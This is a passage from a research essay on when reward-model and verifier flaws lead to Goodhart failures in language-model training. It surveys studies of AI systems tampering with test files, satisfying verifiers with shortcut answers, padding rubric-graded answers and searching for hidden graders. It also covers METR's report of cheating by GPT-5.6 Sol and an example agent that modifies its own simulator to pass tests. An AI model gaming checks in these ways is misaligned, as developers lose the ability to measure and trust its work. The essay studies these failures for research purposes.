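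| Reading, from general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so judges with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than a coin toss. The judges' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. The judges put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes for reading questions and slightly more time than before on the programs.

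Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study shows that a limited check can become less reliable once training has changed the answers. It doesn't show how the harm depends on the time available for checking, because no group of judges had more time. One comparison even goes against the predicted link between limited checking and exploitation. For reading questions, the reward based on judgments without a time limit increased errors by 15.6 points, while the reward based on quick chat preferences increased them by 7.4. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the gap.

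### Exploitation when checking is cheap

If a high cost of checking predicted exploitation, tasks that are inexpensive to check should be fairly safe. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose verifier is a simple program. Each prompt contained a request and at least one constraint, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the program checked only the constraints.

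They trained five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Answer quality, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell for all five models.

Models already on the market have a similar weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program accepted this answer, although it scored 2.00 for quality.

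A defender of the mapping could reply that checking this task properly would take a lot of work, because the judgment would have to cover the request as well as the constraints. The program was a low-effort substitute for that check, and the mapping predicts exploitation in exactly this situation.

This reply doesn't work for the task in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where models received a set of numbers and had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target. A computer can check such an expression exactly with very little computation. But the reward came from a test file, and the model could edit both that file and the one stating the problem. It could therefore earn the reward by changing the test or the target instead of solving the problem.

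Two of the eight models learned to exploit the test through reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. In the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the larger models began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and one was cheating on 96.3% of problems by the end. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

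The cheating rate ranged from almost zero to 96% across these models, although the task, the verifier and the cost of a proper check were the same for all of them, so checking cost can't explain the differences. They depended partly on whether the policy had already seen examples of the exploit. This matches the inspection model in one respect: reinforcement learning can't reward a fake that the policy never writes.

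Khalifa and colleagues left the loophole open on purpose. A developer with an exact check would normally use it, but developers don't always notice that their check is incomplete. *Countdown-Code* cites reports of similar test tampering in the systems companies use to train their models.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compared two checks that cost about the same. Models had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains carrying a red car go east". One check tested whether the model's rule gave the right direction for each train in the problem. A model could pass it without finding such a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

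The other verifier changed the names of the trains and cars before testing the rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

With the simpler verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The simpler verifier's score then kept rising while the other leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Both verifiers are automatic, and changing a few names takes almost no extra work, so a difference in checking cost can't explain the result.

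### What an affordable check leaves out

What a practical check leaves out might predict adversarial exploitation better than the cost of checking does. The table applies this idea to the four training experiments that measured a gap between the reward and a fuller judgment.

| Task | Check that supplied the reward | What it left out | Cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | The rule works for the named trains | Whether the rule depends on the names | Almost nothing |
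| Arithmetic game | The test file reports a pass | Whether the policy changed the files | Almost nothing |
| Following instructions | The answer meets the constraints | Whether it addresses the request | A person or a capable model for a full check |
| Medical and science questions | A model finds the listed content | Most errors, padding and irrelevant material | A specialist for a full check |

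Other code verifiers have similar gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that run only the tests the policy can see, or accept printed output as evidence that a program works. Either kind can reward code that doesn't work.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that better verification of the same criteria can still leave a gap between judgments made with the rubric and without it. They compared the medical policy trained with the costlier verifier against the untrained model. Panel members using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

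The rubrics made this likely because about 90% of their weight went to content that an answer should include, and only 8.6% to checking correctness or penalizing unwanted content. The policy could score higher by adding claims that looked relevant, and its answers became 2.8 times as long. Even a verifier that applied these rubrics without error would have rewarded the additions.

An easy check can sometimes partly make up for omitting a harder one. Yoon and colleagues added a small bonus, which needed no additional judge, for answers that were about as likely under the original model as its own answers to the same request. The models then satisfied the constraints on 34.6% of prompts, compared with 44.9% without the bonus, but quality stayed at 4.59. Simply rewarding likelihood didn't work, because the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases, so the researchers withheld all reward from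 answers above a certain likelihood.

An omission also has to be useful to the policy. In the inspection model, it is more useful when honest work succeeds less often, and several results fit that prediction. Helff and colleagues tested finished models on problems of increasing difficulty and found about 40 shortcuts in the easier half and about 460 in the harder half. GPT-5-nano solved 3% of the hardest problems properly and used a shortcut on 74% of them.

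In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games and then made the games harder. For most combinations of model and game, the models exploited the loopholes more often as difficulty increased. The researchers could detect each exploit automatically at every level, so detecting one took no more effort in the harder games.

Hard problems make a shortcut more valuable because the policy rarely succeeds without one, but the policy still has to discover the shortcut. Olmo 3 32B solved only 2% of the hardest train problems and never used a shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13 shortcuts across 1,000 problems.

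The cost of checking still helps forecast how long exploitation will last. Once Helff and colleagues noticed the shortcut, they could block it by renaming the trains. Without specialists, a developer might not notice that a diabetes policy was adding unsupported claims, and even after noticing would have to pay specialists to find them. A high checking cost therefore makes exploitation harder to detect and repair, though exploitation can also start when checks are cheap.

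### Does trial and error make a policy an adversary?

It is less clear whether these cases count as adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition involves an agent with a different goal, and Gao and colleagues describe a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". Both descriptions suggest that the agent aims at the proxy.

A policy can exploit a verifier without aiming to. If some wrong answers happen to pass, training will make them more common, even if the policy doesn't represent the verifier or the difference between passing and being right. A policy that is adversarial in a stricter sense would represent the verifier, predict what it will accept and choose answers based on that prediction.

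In the rubric experiment, the policy's behavior looks more like trial and error. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The most common type, at 32.9%, was crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. The cheaper verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the more expensive one, but the mix of types hardly differed between verifiers or changed during training. A policy that was learning its particular verifier's weaknesses would probably have produced a more distinctive mix.

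The train experiment is harder to interpret. Some models listed the trains openly, while others wrote the list in the form of a general rule. Helff and colleagues find the disguised version especially concerning because it looks like a real answer, but they acknowledge that their test can't show whether a model represents the shortcut in its reasoning. If answers in the form of a rule pass more often, training could produce the disguise without any intent to conceal.

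When the verifier changes, a policy with a learned habit should keep writing what used to pass until new rewards change the habit. A policy that represents the verifier could change its answers as soon as it learns of the new check, before receiving any reward from it. An experimenter could tell the two apart by describing a new verifier in the prompt and looking at the policy's first answers.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and found about the same gap between proxy and gold reward for both policy sizes. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of the cheap medical verifier rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Larger policies therefore don't necessarily exploit a verifier more, at least within this range.

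More direct evidence suggests that some recent models reason about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models searched for traces of the grader in roughly a quarter to a third of the samples where they could run commands, and did so more often late in training. This suggests that the models represented a grader, though searching for one doesn't always lead to an exploit.

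METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, found that cheating could largely determine its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup.

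| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. But the longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, and they differ only in how METR treats the cheating. In some attempts, the model tried to find out about hidden tests or the expected answer. That is hard to explain unless the model had some representation of how the task was scored, so Gao and colleagues' reason for setting adversarial effects aside no longer holds for the strongest models.

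METR observed this behavior during an evaluation, so the observation doesn't show how the behavior arose in training. The tasks involved software, and at least some had automatic tests. If "adversarial" exploitation includes exploits found by trial and error, the experiments with trains and arithmetic show that easy checks don't prevent it. If it requires the policy to represent the verifier, its link to difficult checking is untested, because none of these studies both varied how difficult checking was and measured whether the policy represented the verifier.

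## Does a long wait for outcomes forecast extremal divergence?

A developer can pay specialists to judge a diabetes plan properly today, but however much it spends, it must wait fifteen years to learn what the patient's health will be then. The mapping pairs this kind of delay with extremal Goodhart.

Suppose the developer wants the policy to prevent kidney disease over fifteen years. The only patients with known outcomes started treatment at least fifteen years ago, on plans that physicians wrote. A reward model fitted to their records learns how kidney disease varied with blood sugar, drugs and follow-up visits among fairly cautious plans. Training then favors the plans that score highest, which may combine lower blood-sugar targets with higher doses than any physician prescribed. If the reward model is wrong about such plans, the developer won't find out for another fifteen years, and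 meanwhile the policy's plans can become even less like those in the records.

### What fresh labels are worth

The best formal support for this argument comes from Gao and colleagues. Developers who train on human feedback often collect new labels on the current policy's answers and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this helps, using their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, then every round adds

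(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabelling therefore adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute α's shortfall to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so on their reading fresh labels reduce only the extremal effect. A long delay leaves the β term uncorrected because it limits k, as the mapping predicts.

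A hypothetical twelve-month project has α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5. The developer starts with labels from old cases and begins another round whenever outcomes for the latest policy arrive.

| Delay | Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.5 | 2.71 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1.25 | 4.44 |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.42 | 7.19 |
| 1 day | 365 | 0.014 | 15.73 |

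Part of the loss from a twelve-month delay comes from training too far. With a single round, gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, so a developer who expected the delay could stop there. Even that peak is less than a third of the gain with a three-month delay.

The formula stops making sense in the bottom row. It has an infinite slope at zero distance, so gold reward would grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round, but they don't know what that distance is.

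They also assume, for simplicity, that α and β stay the same in every round, so the twelfth round offers as much room for improvement as the first. A diabetes policy can't keep improving at that rate, because its plans will approach the best treatment available. They assume too that distances add up, so four rounds of 1.25 take the policy a distance of 5. This is reasonable if every round moves the policy in the same direction. If each new reward model moved it at right angles to all the earlier rounds, four rounds would leave it 2.5 from the start.

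*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on the *AlpacaFarm* benchmark. Overoptimization tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. This supports the claim that fresh labels help, but it suggests that β falls over time instead of staying constant. The results also depended on how each round's policy was initialized, and with some initializations the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The formula has no term for initialization. More rounds probably do help, but the difference between 0.98 and 4.44 is only an illustration.

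New labels may also correct more than the formula suggests. Random label errors can raise β when data is scarce, and another round of labelling adds data. So if gold reward recovers after relabelling, a developer can't conclude that the earlier decline was extremal.

The formula also implies that delay matters only in combination with the speed of training. A policy that moves a distance of 5 in a year, with a three-month delay, gets 1.25 ahead of its latest outcomes. A policy that moves a quarter as fast, with a twelve-month delay, gets just as far ahead. If a policy covers the whole distance overnight, even a one-day delay lets it get the full 5 ahead.

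### Whether past data include the new answers

Distance is only a rough guide to the underlying problem, which is whether past data include the kinds of answers that an optimized policy gives. Researchers call this coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it for a target policy π* and a starting policy π₀ as

C = the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π*

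C is 1 when the two policies are the same, and larger values mean worse coverage. If the target policy always writes an aggressive kind of plan that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, and both policies write such plans in the same way, C is 100.

Poor coverage matters because developers measure a reward model's error on ordinary answers. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error, ε², is 0.01. If all of that error fell on the aggressive 1% of plans, the mean squared error on those plans would be 1. The reward model could then give the worst possible plans a perfect score and still look accurate on average.

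Huang and colleagues prove that no method of selecting answers can rule this out. In the worst case, the selected answers fall short of the target policy's by at least

¼√(C · ε²)

which is 0.25 in the example. The proof covers every method that relies on the same reward model and starting policy, however many answers it draws.

Best-of-n shows how a search reaches answers that the data don't cover. Suppose one plan in 1,000 uses a drug combination with unknown long-term effects, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-10 would choose such a plan 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always. Yet there would be a 61% chance that 500 past plans from the same policy included no such plan. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from best-of-n. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws include better answers, while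 another part grows in proportion to √n, because they also include more of the rare answers that the reward model may misjudge.

Their experiments show that poor coverage creates a risk of failure without making it certain. They used best-of-8,192 to choose a small model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6% with the weakest of four reward models and rose by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with the other three. The KL divergence was about 8 nats each time, because the starting policy and the number of draws were the same. The runs differed in how well each reward model scored the answers that the search found.

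Huang and colleagues also tested a more cautious method that limits how much more likely any answer can become. With the weakest reward model, this method kept accuracy near its original level. A developer facing a long delay can therefore give up some of the possible gain to reduce the risk before outcomes arrive.

Coverage need not depend on how long outcomes take to arrive. If physicians fifteen years ago disagreed widely about treatment, their records would include plans ranging from very mild to very aggressive, and the reward model could learn from all of them. The disagreement, which is a difficulty in the mapping, would then protect against extremal Goodhart. If the physicians had all followed one guideline, coverage would be poor even for outcomes that arrived within a week.

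### A proxy that never changes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme case in which a designer specifies a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent has learned anything about its environment, and never updates the reward. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In the relabelling formula, this is a single round with no limit on optimization.

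They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is a policy with no knowledge, such as an untrained neural network, which achieves little but also does little harm. The lower baseline is a highly capable agent with a randomly chosen goal, which would do much worse because it would rearrange the world for reasons unrelated to what the designer wants.

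Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, where the average is over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability close to the value of pursuing a random goal.

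If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times as many as in the largest training set that Aouad and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because the agent could attain only a few of them.

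The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Reward models are useful because this is usually false. Once a reward model has learned that fainting is bad, it doesn't need a separate example for every patient who might faint. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups whose members have the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, but they assume that an agent can attain either everything in a group or nothing in it. If the groups are broad, such as "the patient stays healthy", a capable agent can nearly always attain at least one outcome in a given group. Then p is close to 1 and the requirement is only a few bits.

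One of their examples shows how delay can hide a failure. A coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Outages immediately become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The agent also modifies the simulator so that its own code keeps passing the tests. Loosening the limits could be extremal or causal Goodhart, and modifying the simulator looks adversarial.

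Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to keep updating the proxy as the designer sees what the agent does. They don't study delay, but a long delay weakens this remedy because feedback on an outcome can't arrive before the outcome. The other is to limit optimization, which works whatever the delay. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed policy if optimization is weak enough.

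### Declines without delay

Gold reward can decline even without a delay. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model could label any answer immediately, but gold reward still peaked and then fell.

Each policy trained against a single reward model that never received fresh labels, as would happen if outcomes never arrived, so the curves support the mechanism behind the pairing. But this argument weakens the link with delay in particular, because a developer may also go without fresh labels when labels are expensive or nobody planned another round. If the budget pays for only one round of labels, k is 1 however quickly they arrive. The relabelling formula therefore supports a link between extremal Goodhart and checking cost as well as it supports one with delay.

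Delay isn't sufficient for a decline either. A space probe may take seven years to reach its target, but engineers can calculate its path from the laws of motion, even if no earlier probe has taken it. A policy trained to plan routes in an accurate simulator could choose routes very different from those of past missions, and the simulated results could still match the true outcome.

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) proposes a method for cases where such a relation has to be learned from data. One model predicts a quick proxy from the case at hand, and another predicts the slow outcome from the proxy. The developer can update the first model often and has to wait for outcomes only to update the second. If the relation between proxy and outcome is stable, old cases are enough to learn it, and the delay does little harm. But the second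 model uses only the proxy, so the method fails if an action affects the outcome in some other way.

### When a quick measure misleads

Medicine has many cases of this kind. Researchers often replace a slow outcome with a quick measure called a surrogate endpoint. One of the best-known failures of a surrogate occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which studied patients who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack. It tested the hypothesis that suppressing these beats would reduce sudden deaths. The researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

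After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 7% of patients on the drugs had a cardiac arrest or died from an arrhythmia within a year, compared with 4% on placebo. Suppressing the beats was supposed to prevent these arrests and deaths.

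This was a failure of a proxy for a slow outcome, but it doesn't look extremal. Plenty of people have few extra heartbeats, so the drugs didn't push the proxy to an unfamiliar level. Doctors had assumed that removing the extra beats would make patients as safe as people who never had them. That mistake is causal Goodhart, which the mapping doesn't link to any of the three difficulties. A damaged heart with drug-suppressed beats was an unfamiliar combination, but every new treatment is unfamiliar in some respect. Counting that as extremal would make nearly all causal failures extremal too.

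Deaths were also rare, which helped hide the problem. With 50 patients in each group, the same rates would lead to about four deaths on the drugs and two on placebo. A doctor who waited ten months for outcomes but treated only a few dozen patients would probably not have noticed the problem.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states that a surrogate meets it if, once we know the surrogate and the patient's characteristics before treatment, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the final outcome. The heart drugs evidently failed this test, because patients on them were in more danger than we would have predicted from their heartbeats.

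Athey and colleagues built on the criterion with a method called the surrogate index. A researcher uses historical records to predict the slow outcome from several quick measures, runs a short experiment on a new treatment, and applies the prediction to the quick measures in each group. Using several measures makes it more plausible that together they capture the whole effect of the treatment. The method requires both Prentice's criterion and comparability, which means that the quick measures predict the outcome the same way in the records and the experiment.

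These conditions help separate the ways a long delay can lead to failure. Suppose that in old records 30% of patients with high blood sugar developed kidney disease, compared with 10% of those with low blood sugar. A new policy moves every patient from high to low, so the index predicts the rate will fall from 30% to 10%. The other rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| What is true of the new policy | Actual rate | Requirement that fails |
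|---|---|---|
| Lowering blood sugar has the expected benefit | 10% | None |
| Poor general health causes both problems, so lowering blood sugar doesn't help | 30% | Prentice's criterion |
| The drugs lower blood sugar but also damage the kidneys | 25% | Prentice's criterion |
| Today's patients are older, and low blood sugar protects them less | 20% | Comparability |
| The policy lowers blood sugar further than in any record | Unknown | Coverage |

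Every row has a fifteen-year delay, but only the bottom row is clearly extremal. Poor general health is a standard example of causal Goodhart, and kidney damage is causal in a looser sense, because the drugs affect the outcome without going through the proxy. The change in patients isn't a Goodhart effect, because it would make the prediction wrong even if nobody had optimized anything.

Causal failures don't seem to be rare. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), effects that bypass the surrogate are common in practice. Hidden common causes can be just as harmful. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how they can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a product change increases short-term engagement but reduces customer retention.

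*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* also points out that researchers can't directly check the surrogate's key condition unless they observe the treatment and the long-term outcome together. When outcomes take years to arrive, researchers must wait that long to directly check the condition for any new treatment. A long wait therefore predicts that a developer will be slow to discover a bad proxy, whatever made it bad.

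Earlier experiments can provide some evidence sooner. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on practice in technology companies, distinguishes surrogates based on observation from those based on experiments. If a company followed some past experiments for long enough, it can see whether changes that improved a quick measure also improved the slow outcome. This is a more direct check for causal errors than a correlation across users. But past experiments mostly tested modest changes, so they provide less evidence about strong optimization.

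### Training on forecasts that resolve late

Forecasting looks like an ideal test because the main obstacle to checking a forecast is the wait for the outcome. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In a larger run, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

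The model read each question along with news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p. Its reward was −(p − y)², where y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error (p − y)² is called the Brier score, and a forecaster minimizes it on average by reporting the probability they believe. All the questions had already resolved, so training didn't require waiting for outcomes. The researchers presented the questions in date order and tested the model on 1,265 questions from after the last training outcome.

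| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

The trained model was more accurate than o1 but much less accurate than the market. Training on slow outcomes therefore worked reasonably well here, at least for questions that came soon after the training data.

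Turtel and colleagues did see failures along the way. In one version, 39.3% of the forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers traced this to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 90% forecast has the higher average reward, −0.09 compared with −0.10, because the 100% forecast is penalized heavily when the event doesn't happen. But after GRPO's division, the higher-scoring forecast in a group of two always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between them. The 100% forecast scores higher whenever the event happens, which is nine times out of ten, so training favors it.

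Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Neither problem shows a proxy becoming inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, because the main reward was the real outcome. The overconfidence would also occur if every question resolved immediately.

Forecasting is a poor stand-in for medicine because a forecast usually doesn't change the event. Once an election is over, we can score any forecast a policy might have made against the result, including one that no earlier forecaster would have considered. A patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received, so to learn the outcome of a new treatment plan, someone has to follow it and wait. Delay is therefore much more likely to leave a policy without relevant data when the policy's answers affect the outcome.

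Forecasts about new kinds of events can still go wrong, and live training would show whether waiting makes this worse. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment in which a model forecasts real events and receives the reward after each event resolves. By then, training may have changed the policy that made the forecast. An experimenter could use such an environment to compare questions that resolve in a day with similar ones that take a month.

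Some developers avoid the wait by rewarding the forecasting process instead of the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are noisy as well as late, because a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. A rubric can score the research behind a forecast immediately, but a policy can then exploit the rubric, as the medical policies of Mahmoud and colleagues did. Slow outcomes would then have led to the failure that the mapping assigns to costly checks.

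### An experiment that varies only the delay

No published experiment appears to have measured overoptimization curves while varying only the delay. Gao and colleagues' setup could be adapted to do this. A gold model would label the policy's answers throughout training, but the reward model would receive each label only after a fixed number of steps, such as 10, 100 or 1,000. The task, number of labels and total KL divergence would be the same in every run.

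If delay is harmful, gold reward should be lower when labels arrive later. Another run could combine the longest delay with slower training, so that the policy moves no further between labels than it does with a short delay. If this removed the harm, the distance the policy moves between labels would predict harm better than waiting time does.

The experimenter would also need to check which answers the reward model gets wrong. Under extremal Goodhart, its errors should be concentrated among answers unlike the labelled ones. Changing one feature at a time and rescoring the answers, as in the simulation of answer length, would show whether the failure was partly causal.

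## Does testing the checker predict failure better than the three measures?

When a developer replaces a slow outcome with a rubric, delay can become a checking problem. The other two difficulties can also turn into different ones, so the three measures may not give separate forecasts. Instead of forecasting from these measures, a developer could wait until the verifier is built and test it before training.

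### How one difficulty becomes another

Suppose a developer has $10 to spend on judging each diabetes plan. If a judgment costs $2, the developer can average five raters, but if it costs $10, the developer can afford only one. With a correlation of 0.5 between raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for five raters and 0.50 for one. The higher price makes the final labels much noisier, even though individual raters disagree equally in both cases. The developer could spend more to reduce the noise, but a reliability of 0.9 takes nine raters, which costs $18 per plan at the lower price and $90 at the higher one.

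The developer can often choose between quick and careful judgments of the same plan. If quick raters' judgments have a correlation of 0.3 and careful raters' 0.6, the average of five quick judgments has a reliability of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for one careful judgment. The quick judgments are better only if their errors are independent. If none of the quick raters has time to check for drug interactions, the cheaper judgments share an error that averaging can't remove. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) finds that a mixture of cheap and expensive labels sometimes works better than either kind alone.

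Pay can also affect how carefully people work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models raters who may rely on an AI assistant instead of judging for themselves. It proposes including tasks on which the assistant's answer is deliberately wrong, and paying a bonus to raters who get them right. Without such a safeguard, underpaid raters who all copied the same assistant would share all its mistakes, so a low budget would produce almost no measured disagreement but a large systematic error.

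When an outcome takes years to observe, the developer has to choose a substitute for it. Training on a three-month blood test risks a systematic error, because the test may not capture what protects the kidneys. Asking specialists to predict each patient's health in fifteen years brings back the problems of disagreement and cost. The type of failure depends on which substitute the developer chose, which can't be inferred from the length of the delay.

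### A task with a computable true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* comes closest to testing whether a developer can predict the failure from the verifier. It uses a task where a computer can calculate the true reward of every answer. A program called a gate allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. Its decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and what the message contains. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all.

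The model being trained reads the gate's rules, the situation and the decision, then writes a short explanation of the decision. Another program lists the features that the explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers, using whichever set it covers best. The true reward is

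2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three earns 1. One that cites them along with five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 3/8, so it earns 0.55.

### What the audit measures

The researchers built seven flawed verifiers and tested each one without the model they planned to train. They wrote explanations for the test, choosing which features each one cited. Some were faithful, some were incomplete and some were padded with every feature. They then compared each verifier's scores with the true rewards.

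Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two answers, with a tie counted as half an error. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. The researchers call a verifier optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if negative.

For example, suppose three explanations have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a verifier gives them 0.8, 1.0 and 0.3. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so its selection error is one third, and its signed gap is +0.1. A verifier that scored every explanation 0.2 too low would have a signed gap of −0.2 but a selection error of zero. GRPO would train the policy the same way with this verifier as with an exact one.

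The audit on the gates used for training gave these results:

| Verifier | What it scores | Selection error | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 |
| Sufficiency | How far the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall only | Recall, ignoring precision | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Random noise | The true formula, after a 15% chance of flipping whether each feature counts as cited | 0.192 | −0.060 |
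| Language-model judge | The true formula, with a language model listing the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 |
| Missing rule | The true formula, applied to a gate with one rule deleted | 0.066 | −0.083 |
| Coarse groups | The true formula, applied to groups of related features | 0.036 | +0.020 |

The researchers also measured saturation, which occurs when a verifier gives every answer in a group the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Unlike the other two statistics, saturation depends on the policy's answers, so estimating it takes a short pilot run.

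### Four outcomes

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. The exact verifier also scored every answer, but the model trained on those scores only in the control runs. Before training, the model's average true reward was 0.731 on 96 situations from gates that it never trained on. The table shows the results after training, with two figures where the researchers did two runs.

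| Verifier during training | Steps with a learning signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 9% | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | 100% | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | 100%, 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | 100% | 0.641 |
| Language-model judge | 83% | 0.865 |
| Missing rule | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
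| Coarse groups | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |

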